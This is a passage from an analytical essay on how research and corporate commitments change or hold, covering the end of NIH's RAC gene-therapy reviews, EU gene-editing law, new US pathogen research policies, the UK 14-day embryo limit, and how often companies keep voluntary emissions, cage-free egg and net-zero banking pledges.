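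The scandal kept the RAC in existence for another two decades. In 2000 NIH moved its review ahead of those by university committees, so that the committees would know the RAC's opinion before they decided. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials.

NIH ended the RAC's case-by-case reviews in April 2019. NIH (2019) argued that the FDA and local committees now reviewed the same issues, and that there was too little evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research. It had published the plan eight months earlier and received 43 comments. Some commenters warned that no other body discussed these trials in public. Others thought that the Guidelines protected the committee's functions better than a separate charter would. NIH went ahead anyway. It stopped updating the database, renamed the committee NExTRAC and asked it to discuss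 emerging technologies in general.

Few institutions have given up an early commitment this openly, and the complaint about duplicate paperwork was reasonable. The loss of public review is harder to defend, because the FDA's confidential review does not replace a meeting that anyone can attend.

The institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which review experiments at each university or company, lasted longer than the RAC. Scientists had resisted local control in 1976 because they did not want colleagues second-guessing their plans. They preferred to deal with NIH, but waiting for it to approve every change was slow. As NIH loosened the rules, it handed more decisions to the IBCs. Some commenters on NIH's 2018 plan to end the RAC's reviews doubted that the IBCs had enough expertise to manage without the RAC. NIH replied that the IBCs had always been responsible for reviewing the biosafety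 of gene therapy trials and could bring in outside experts.

### Europe's rules hardened

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted two directives on genetic engineering in 1990. One covered contained work with modified micro-organisms, in laboratories and factories, and the other the release of modified organisms into the environment, including as crops. *Biosafety worldwide*, a history by Belgium's biosafety service (biosafety.be), explains that countries could set stricter rules for contained work but had to follow common rules for releases, which lawmakers designed to prevent differences between national markets.

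In 2001 the EU replaced its directive on the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) with a stricter one. Anyone who wanted to release or sell a GMO first had to submit a detailed assessment of the risks to the environment, according to the Hungarian government's *Which regulations control gene technology activities within the EU?*. The new law exempted older methods of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and then keep the useful ones.

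Gene editing did not fit neatly into this scheme. A breeder using a tool such as CRISPR can change a chosen stretch of a plant's DNA without leaving any foreign DNA behind. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-528/16 Confédération paysanne and Others* (2018) that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that only techniques with a long safety record are exempt from the directive's requirements. Gene editing was too new to have such a record, so the requirements applied to it. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who was growing an edited cabbage at the time, said, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018).

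Britain's animal research law of 1876 became outdated because it did not cover new experiments. The European directive had the opposite problem, since its definition was broad enough to cover a technique its drafters had never seen. The court's caution was fairly sensible, because a new method has a shorter safety record. But its ruling also meant that a plant with one precise edit needed a full risk assessment, while a plant with hundreds of random mutations from radiation did not.

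Changing the law took almost eight years. EU governments asked for a study in 2019, and the European Commission published one in 2021 and proposed a new regulation in July 2023. Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The regulation came into force a month later, but edited plants remain under the old rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Suppose a breeder switches off a gene in wheat to make it resist a disease. If the change is small enough that conventional breeding could have produced it, the wheat falls into category 1. The breeder has to apply for that status and label the seed bags, and the variety goes into a public database, but most of the GMO rules don't apply to it. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category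 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. Countries may also ban farmers from growing them.

Some of the rules have little to do with how much the DNA changed. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides goes into category 2 even if the edit is tiny, and organic farmers are not allowed to use plants from either category. These rules probably reflect long-standing arguments over pesticides and organic farming more than new evidence about gene editing.

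Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) called the regulation the most radical change to EU rules on GMOs in three decades. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of genetically modified crops, sees it as deregulating the vast majority of the new plants, even though they still meet the legal definition of a GMO. Before proposing the change, the Commission assessed its likely effects and drew on work by the EU food safety authority, so there is a stronger case here than with the Digital Omnibus that the rules changed because of what regulators had learned. But learning wasn't the only motive, since the Commission also listed competitiveness among its aims.

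The rules may loosen further. In December 2025 the Commission proposed easier rules for some modified micro-organisms. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported that health ministers agreed on their position in June 2026. Inf’OGM expected negotiations with Parliament to start in early 2027 if its members amended the text.

Europe changed its rules more slowly, partly because they were law. NIH's director could amend the Guidelines after a month's notice and a committee meeting, while European reformers needed a proposal from the Commission and then the agreement of Parliament and most national governments. The comparison is not quite fair, because the American Guidelines mainly covered laboratories, whereas European lawmakers were dealing with food and farming, where consumers and organic growers had their own reasons to defend strict rules.

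### American rules since 2025

Meanwhile, NIH had kept adding to the Guidelines. NIH (2024) introduced requirements for research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population faster than normal inheritance does. It then told institutions to publish the minutes of IBC meetings held from June 2025, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Outsiders can now check how often these committees turn anything down or demand changes.

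In September 2025 NIH announced a review of all its biosafety rules. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), published the following August, would replace the Guidelines altogether and close a gap that dates back to Asilomar. The Guidelines apply to recombinant or synthetic DNA, so they do not require an IBC to review work on a natural pathogen. Separate federal rules cover the most dangerous pathogens, and many institutions already ask their IBCs to review all pathogen research. Still, for half a century the main test for review under the Guidelines has been whether someone altered an organism's genes, because that was what worried scientists in 1975.

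The new policy would cover natural agents that cause human disease as well as modified ones, along with toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease). It would also make low-risk work easier. A single IBC member could approve certain experiments, which the Guidelines do not allow, and the policy would no longer cover modified plants, as a comparison table from NIH (2026) shows. In return, institutions would have to post every incident report online, even for accidents too minor to report to NIH. NIH would also have to approve each institution's written assurance that it complies, much like the one American animal laboratories give.

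The proposed policy looks more like an update than a retreat, since it would widen the scope of the rules while reducing the work on cases that NIH considers safe. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026 and planned to publish the final version that autumn. The policy would take effect six months after publication, and the Guidelines would remain in force until then.

The White House took a harder line on gain-of-function research, which alters a microbe in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread, usually to learn how it might evolve. The COVID-19 pandemic, and the unresolved argument over whether it began with a laboratory accident, had made this work politically damaging to support. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.

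That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or defeating a vaccine. Under the 1976 approach, a scientist could do most kinds of risky work in a secure enough laboratory. The new policy denies funding to any research that meets its definition, however secure the laboratory.

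For a borderline project, the scientist first declares in writing whether the work might qualify. If it might, the scientist and a panel of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits, and plan changes to keep the experiment within the permitted limits. A single independent, government-wide board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Scientists who file a false declaration or fail to report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

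Even some supporters of tighter regulation worry that the policy's wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy counts research as potentially dangerous if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a harmful outcome, and experts will disagree about that. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy cites no new findings about how likely accidents in this research are. If loosening a rule without new evidence is a bad sign, tightening one without it also deserves some suspicion, although a possible pandemic is a better reason for caution than most.

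Like the 1976 Guidelines, the ban applies only to federally funded research. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. This gap has become more important as companies have paid for more of the research. Walters cites figures showing that American industry's spending on health research tripled from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, overtaking federal spending.

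Officials must review the policy at least every four years, whereas the first Guidelines had no revision clause. Recent rules in this area have instead changed too soon, before anyone had much experience of working under them. The new policy replaces one from 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed the order to revise or replace it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists that projects flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until the agencies had issued their guidance and set up the review board.

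## What happens when a limit that cost nothing starts to bind?

Almost every country that explicitly permits research on human embryos requires scientists to stop growing them 14 days after fertilisation. When the limit was new, it didn't restrict anyone's research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than five or six days. In 2016, two laboratories reached the limit. The rules on gene splicing had become more of a burden as evidence about the danger grew, but the embryo limit became a burden suddenly, when people were no closer to agreeing on what they owe a human embryo.

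### Why fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. A year later the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare cautiously supported research on embryos, provided nobody kept them alive past 14 days, about when an embryo finishes implanting in the womb. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, 14 days seemed more than enough time for any research.

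A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. Parliament put it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which made it a crime to grow an embryo in the lab beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is the first sign of the embryo separating into the layers that later form the body.

Warnock's committee had two main reasons for stopping around then. Until the streak forms, an embryo can still split into twins, so arguably it is not yet one definite individual. The committee also wanted to be sure the embryo could not feel pain. The essay *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet* explains that the nervous system starts to develop at about day 17, and that the committee subtracted a few days to be safe. The embryologist Anne McLaren strongly influenced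 the scientific side of the argument, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*.

Other people would choose other days.

| Days after fertilisation | What happens | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| **5–6** | Embryos in the laboratory died by this point in the 1980s | Nobody could go further |
| **About 14** | Implantation ends | The American board's marker |
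| **About 14–15** | The primitive streak forms and twinning stops | The embryo is now one individual |
| **About 17** | The nervous system starts to develop | A cautious starting point for pain |
| **About 28** | Tissue from miscarriages and abortions becomes available | Researchers have less need of embryos |
| **40** | The soul arrives, in Jewish thought and on the earliest Islamic date | The embryo's moral standing rises |

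*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* rightly argues that the choice of 14 days was not arbitrary. There were reasons to stop at around two weeks, but they could also have supported day 13 or day 16. Warnock's committee did not believe that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains, the committee wanted to allow some research while recognising how sensitive the subject was.

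The compromise was easier to accept because it required so little of researchers. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*, an opinion piece against changing the rule, says the limit eased public concern and satisfied researchers because it was far beyond what they could do. Chan's *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018) describes how widely other countries copied it. But their agreement is weak evidence of how strongly any of them believed in the limit, because none of them had to give anything up.

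### The experiments that reached the limit

In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos for about two weeks. *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape* gives the time as 12 to 13 days, while the Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, gives it as 14. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed.

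The Cambridge team would have committed a crime by continuing, but the Rockefeller team stopped out of respect for an international norm, so the limit changed what scientists did even without a criminal penalty. They probably didn't sacrifice much by stopping, though, since they already had a striking result to publish.

At first there was little urgency to change the 14-day rule. The Nuffield Council held a workshop in 2017 and saw no significant grounds to expect rapid progress from growing embryos for longer. Scientists had only just become able to study the second week of development and still had plenty to learn about it. By June 2026, however, the Nuffield Council was reporting that laboratories were now destroying embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than technical limits.

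Researchers want to see how embryos develop between about day 14 and day 28, a period they call the "black box". The heart and other organs begin to form in these weeks, and some miscarriages and birth defects, such as spina bifida, may start then. To study later stages, scientists can use tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or abortion, although it is hard to get. Embryos are scarce too. IVF patients in Britain donated about 17,000 to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019, so supporters of a longer limit want to learn as much as possible from each one.

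The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for a longer limit, says the rule also discourages shorter experiments, because researchers struggle to get permission and funding for any that come close to 14 days. If so, the rule restricts more research than it formally bans. But the benefits of extending the limit are uncertain, partly because nobody knows how closely an embryo in a dish would resemble one in the womb by the third or fourth week.

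### Scientists dropped the limit, but Parliament kept it

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's professional association, publishes guidelines on which experiments its members should avoid. Until 2021, the guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. That year the ISSCR removed the prohibition without setting a new limit, and recommended that specialists review such proposals case by case. The guidelines have no legal force, so the change gave British scientists no new freedom.

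Meanwhile, the limit in the 1990 Act has not changed, most likely because the people it restricts are not the people who can change it. ISSCR's members do the kind of research that the limit restricts, so once it began to bind, the society was holding back its own members. It could also change its guidelines without asking anyone else, much as Anthropic could withdraw its commitment to pause AI development. The Act restricts British scientists, but only Parliament can change it. Politicians lose almost nothing by keeping the limit, and changing it would mean a public argument about embryos.

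Even people who want reform are nervous about that argument. Ruth Deech, a former head of the British fertility regulator, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that legislators might "pile in with restrictions" if they reopened the Act. Supporters of a long-standing compromise may therefore help protect it because they fear that any new one would be worse.

The difference may also arise because ISSCR writes for scientists in many countries and can leave each government to set its own limit, whereas a national law has to define what is a crime. Two cases are too few to show how much this matters.

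### Twenty-eight days or thirty?

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British fertility clinics and embryo research, asked the government in 2023 to modernise the Act. A year later, it took up the 14-day limit again. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record clear majority support, though not unanimity, for raising the maximum to 28 days. Scientists would have to justify going past 14 days for each project and request only the extra time it needed.

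The members considered a firm upper limit important for public confidence. They chose 28 days partly because researchers can use donated tissue after that. So the new limit, like the old one, would apply at a point where researchers lose relatively little by stopping.

The proposal would also remove the part of the law most closely tied to biology. Peter Thompson, the regulator's chief executive, confirmed that Parliament would have to delete or change the reference to the primitive streak, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024). Otherwise researchers would still have to stop at about two weeks. The Health Council of the Netherlands, an advisory body, also recommended a 28-day limit in October 2023, and HFEA staff told the November meeting that Sweden and Norway were considering it too.

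Little has happened in Parliament since. When the Lords debated fertility law on 4 June 2026, the minister, Judith Blake, said that the government had no time to reform the Act in the current session but was considering its options (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)). In its briefing for peers, the regulator asked for changes on patient protection, new kinds of fertility services and penalties for clinics, but not on the 14-day limit (HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026)).

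On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a limit of 30 days, going slightly further than the regulator. In June it had said it aimed to give the government evidence about the options, not to advocate a particular outcome. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, welcomed the proposal in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, provided there was robust review and oversight.

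For now the limit is still 14 days, after a decade of restricting researchers. This is weaker evidence of political commitment than it appears, because Parliament last amended the Act by statute in 2008, when the limit still restricted nobody, and hasn't since had to decide whether to keep a limit that holds back research. Similarly, ministers blamed a crowded timetable for leaving the Victorian animal research law in place.

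### Embryo models

Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that mimic parts of an early embryo's development, without using an egg or sperm. The 1990 Act predates these embryo models and does not clearly cover them. In practice, British scientists work on them outside the regulator's licensing system. The models do not necessarily develop at the same pace as an embryo, so a count of days would be a poor guide to how far one has developed.

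A court could still decide that some embryo models count as embryos. The Nuffield Council warns that this could halt research on them, as a similar legal interpretation effectively did in Australia. The European Court of Justice also ruled that an old law covered a new technology, in its case gene-edited plants.

In 2024 the research network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice for work on embryo models. The Nuffield Council supports the code as a first step but doubts it will be enough in the long run. The Council wants Parliament to state that models are not embryos, ban anyone from implanting one in a person or animal for reproduction, and let regulators try out suitable rules. In July 2025 a health minister said the government had not formally assessed how to regulate the models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo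 Experiments* (2025).

The gap matters because one of Warnock's reasons for the limit, preventing pain, could eventually apply to the models. If a future model could feel pain, the limit might not cover it.

The gap takes some pressure off the limit by letting scientists study embryo models instead. But the models have also given scientists another reason to ask for a longer limit, because researchers have to check a model against real embryos to know whether it is accurate, and the law stops them from doing this for the third and fourth weeks.

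### Does it matter that the line was once free?

Defenders of a fixed limit value it partly because it is simple. It is easy to tell whether an embryo has been kept past 14 days, but outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a committee had been too generous with a particular project. People who disagree about embryos can also accept the same limit for different reasons. If scientists can move the limit soon after reaching it, the public may reasonably expect the next one to move as well.

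Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. She points out that it hardly restricted scientists when they accepted it, and that they began asking for an extension once they could go further. It may have been only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". If she is right, scientists have no special reason to keep to 14 days now that the limit restricts their work.

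That doesn't mean Smajdor supports the new proposal. She notes that the public hears about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain the most from it, and that their earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated. Her account of the limit's history can support either side. Someone who thinks the limit was never a principle can move it with a clear conscience, but the public may conclude that scientists agreed to stop only where they would have had to stop anyway.

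Her objection is weaker against people who hold one of the original reasons for the limit. Guli Francis-Dehqani, the Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her three children after fertility treatment, told the Lords that she still opposed going past 14 days. She gave moral weight to the point at which an embryo becomes an individual, which doesn't depend on what laboratories can do. The argument from pain depends more on evidence. HFEA staff told the November meeting that research had clarified earlier concerns about sentience, so someone who cares only about pain could accept a later limit without abandoning a principle.

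Most of the case for change, however, is about what the limit prevents scientists from learning, and much less of it is about new evidence on what an embryo is or can feel. The commitment seems to be loosening because it now restricts research. But Warnock's committee was weighing the value of research against respect for the embryo, and it is reasonable to weigh them again if the research has become more valuable.

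Reformers have some public support. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people for the BBC, 48 percent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 percent wanted to keep it at 14, and 10 percent wanted to ban embryo research. Almost a quarter didn't know. Participants in a 2023 public dialogue were fairly open to a modest extension but worried about where it would lead.

Chan treats the line as a fence where society stops and decides whether to go on, which is probably the best defence of having drawn it so early. It has worked roughly that way in Britain. Scientists stopped there in 2016, and the regulator, ethicists and members of the public have since had ten years to argue about the next step, because the scientists had no power to move the line themselves.

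## How often do companies keep voluntary pledges?

A company can usually rewrite its own pledge, whereas British embryo researchers could not move the limit they had reached. Even so, companies seem to keep many of their pledges. Campaigners counted 92 percent of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024 as fulfilled, and about 61 percent of companies with emissions targets for 2020 reported meeting them. Neither figure measures how much difference the pledges made. To test that, researchers compared members of two older American schemes with companies that had promised nothing, and the members of each scheme as a group did no better.

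### Members and non-members

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices and required companies to keep reducing waste. They didn't specify by how much, so a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

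King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored about 1,500 companies on how far their plants were above or below that level.

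The companies that joined were already dirtier than others in their line of business. They then improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant after controlling for permanent differences between companies. The safest reading is that membership brought no extra improvement. A member's own figures could still have looked impressive, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

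The study's main weakness is that it measured routine emissions, which were only one of the things the codes were meant to improve. Accidents had caused much of the public anger, and routine emissions are a poor guide to the risk of another accident like Bhopal. Comparing members with non-members may also hide a benefit of the programme. The industry's progress sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out.

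American electricity companies made voluntary climate pledges in 1995. Bill Clinton's administration was considering tradable limits on greenhouse gases, and the companies hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary. Under the Climate Challenge programme, each company agreed its own commitments for 2000 with the Department of Energy and could leave "without penalty".

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) followed 132 large utilities, of which 62 joined a voluntary environmental agreement at its official launch, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The study compared their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity, adjusting for each utility's estimated chance of joining because some kinds of utility were more likely to join than others. Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. Early joiners cut their emission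 rates significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners did not.

The estimate implies that an average utility would have cut its emission rate by about 70 percent in four years by joining early. A cut that large is hard to believe for companies that burned mostly fossil fuels, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

The early joiners also differed from the rest before the programme began. They faced more political pressure and had already spent more on pollution controls, so they might have cut their emissions without joining. Late joiners had spent even less than the utilities that never joined. By October 1996 the government was announcing large promised cuts, and a latecomer could share the credit while changing little, much as Meyer and Rowan's account of symbolic compliance would predict.

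### The targets that vanished

In 2017 the airline Finnair said that by 2020 it would lower the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 percent from 2013 levels. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements in 2020 did not mention the target. The airline had instead set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

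Companies often drop voluntary pledges quietly. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020 and reported them to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. Of these, 633 met their target, 88 missed it, and 320 either stopped reporting on it or moved it to a later date. The study is probably the best direct measure of quiet dropping in any field.

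The researchers could work out the outcome of 117 of the vanished targets, all of them for a company's total emissions, and found that companies would have missed 63 percent. If companies missed the same share of all 320 vanished targets, which is a guess, about 72 percent of all the companies studied met their targets.

| Way of counting | Share that met the target |
|---|---|
| Only companies that reported an outcome | 88% |
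| All companies, counting every vanished target as missed | 61% |
| All companies, if 37% of the vanished targets were in fact met | About 72% |

The gap between 88 and 61 percent comes entirely from how one counts silence. Anyone scoring the pledges AI companies made to the White House has to make the same choice.

Missing a target had almost no visible consequences. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the shortfall in their reports. None of the 88 issued a press release about it, and the press covered only three of the failures. On average, the failures had no significant effect on share prices or environmental ratings. But companies that announced new targets got wide press coverage and approval from the ratings agencies.

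Admitting a missed target may even have hurt companies. The three failures that reached the press were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz then fell relative to the market, and both companies later received environmental proposals from shareholders, according to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*. Two companies are weak evidence, but a manager deciding whether to mention a missed target would probably notice them. Companies that stayed silent had less to fear, because the researchers' agreement with CDP forbids the researchers to name companies whose targets disappeared.

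The rate for companies in general is probably lower than 61 percent, because businesses that report their targets to CDP are likely to be more committed than most. The study also has no comparison group. Some companies would have hit a modest target anyway, and the pandemic lowered many companies' emissions in 2020. CarbonCopy reports that targets vanished most often in the energy sector, at about 39 percent. Finance and healthcare, which had less to cut, were among the sectors with the most successes.

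*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), by the same researchers, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors seem to have had some idea of which targets would cost money, since the falls presumably didn't cause the cuts. If so, a target that lowers the share price when it is announced is a better sign of follow-through than one that doesn't.

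### Who keeps count of the eggs?

Campaigners have watched cage-free egg pledges much more closely. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, publishes a yearly report that sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs" (The Humane League, *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report*, 2025). In August 2025 the coalition counted 92 percent of pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier as fulfilled, up from 89 percent the year before (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, 2025).

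The figure gives a small restaurant chain's pledge the same weight as a supermarket's, regardless of how many eggs each buys. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reported that 45.7 percent of American laying hens were in cage-free housing at the time. The two numbers are compatible because many egg buyers never made a pledge, but the second is a better measure of how hens live.

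The count also stops just before 2025, a difficult year for cage-free pledges. Kroger, a large American grocery chain, broke its promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Mukha (2026) reports in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* that most businesses that made the same promise for China haven't kept it either. But the Open Wing Alliance says that most companies with global pledges did reach their 2025 goals.

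Some companies also drop their egg pledges without announcing it. When The Humane League (2026) checked American food manufacturers whose deadlines had passed, most had followed through, including PepsiCo and Hershey, but some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, names Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among those that fell short. Unilever was among the companies praised in August 2025. By September 2026, The Humane League was accusing it and five other global brands of abandoning their commitments, and said in *Tell Corporate Execs* that some of the six had removed the deadlines from their websites.

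Unlike with emissions targets, people noticed when companies broke these pledges. Campaigners can name the companies, and they put pressure on individual executives. Animal Equality's *Greg Foran* (2026) includes a video of the group asking Kroger's chief executive why the company had abandoned its promise. The group also invited supporters to email him. The group says he had no answer, so exposure evidently doesn't always work.

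### How the banks' alliance ended

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under a United Nations finance programme and closed four years later. Its member banks jointly pledged to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Large banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, around the time of Donald Trump's election. The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada (ESG Dive, 2025). Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). The alliance responded by dropping one of its membership requirements (Singapore Law Watch, *Regulators, industry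 groups may need to fill gap*, 2025) and publishing more flexible guidance in April 2025 (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025).

In August 2025 the alliance asked its members to vote on replacing the membership body with published guidance, and it closed on 3 October. This was an open repeal because members ended the alliance by an announced vote, but the organisers were less open about why. UNEP FI (2025), the UN programme behind the alliance, presented the new arrangement as "the most appropriate model" for supporting banks and urged them to keep their own net-zero commitments.

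Some companies kept their pledges. By early 2025, Wells Fargo had abandoned its own climate goals for 2030 and 2050, but the other five major American banks still had theirs, according to *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The Sierra Club thought even those targets were too weak. Singapore's three member banks also continued with their plans.

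A similar alliance for asset managers, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, survived by dropping more of its requirements. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. The initiative kept its name, but in October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

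Joint pledges are probably prone to this kind of collapse, because each large departure makes it less conspicuous, and so easier, for the remaining members to leave. But the same political change affected all the American banks at once, and many might have left even if no other bank had.

### Which features go with keeping a pledge?

Companies kept the egg pledges, which campaigners watched, more often than the emissions targets. This doesn't establish that outside monitoring works, because the egg pledges may also have been easier to keep. A supermarket can switch to cage-free eggs by paying more for them, while an energy company may have to rebuild its business to cut emissions.

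Laws also helped make companies keep their pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the EU has banned bare battery cages since 2012 and that ten American states have banned the cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them. Faunalytics raises this as a reason to doubt that campaigns caused companies to make pledges, but it applies equally to keeping them, since a company that sells eggs in those places has to do part of what it promised anyway.

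These counts also can't show whether deadlines help, because every pledge in them had one. Outsiders know when to check a pledge that has a deadline, but this helps only if someone checks. Lu and colleagues found no press coverage of the 320 cases in which a company's target disappeared.

The evidence on sanctions is a little better. American nuclear power companies also regulate themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute has twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox think its access to real penalties may explain why it did better than Responsible Care. They also note that it dealt with fewer companies, which faced less competition, so comparing the two industries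 can't show whether penalties made the difference.

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes are backed by campaigners or the threat of regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and need a forum for revising the rules as they grow. This is plausible, but it is a correlation, and companies that agree to outside checks may be the ones that already planned to comply.

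Legal backing is the factor most likely to cause companies to keep their pledges, because a law applies to them whether or not they intended to. But the law can also make a voluntary pledge harder to keep. Antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, which is partly why the chemical association relied on gentle pressure. Big banks left their climate alliance partly because they feared lawsuits under the same rules.

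## Does a small first step lead to larger ones or take their place?

If laws do more than anything else to make companies keep their pledges, it matters whether a voluntary pledge makes a law more or less likely. A small commitment may lead to larger ones, because people find that they can live with it and the next step then looks less daunting. It may also take their place. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) describe how the public could see companies acting, conclude that they are dealing with the problem, and stop seeing a need for legislation.

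Psychologists have found some support for both ideas, although the most famous results have shrunk as other researchers repeated them.

### The foot in the door

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, they phoned housewives and asked to send five or six men to their homes for two hours to list every household product in the cupboards. Among women the researchers had called three days earlier with a few easy questions about soap, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those they had not contacted before.

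In the second experiment, residents were asked to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. Only 17 percent of those with no earlier contact agreed. Agreement rose to 76 percent among residents whom a different researcher had asked about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Even when the earlier request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, nearly half agreed. The groups were small, at around 20 to 25 people each.

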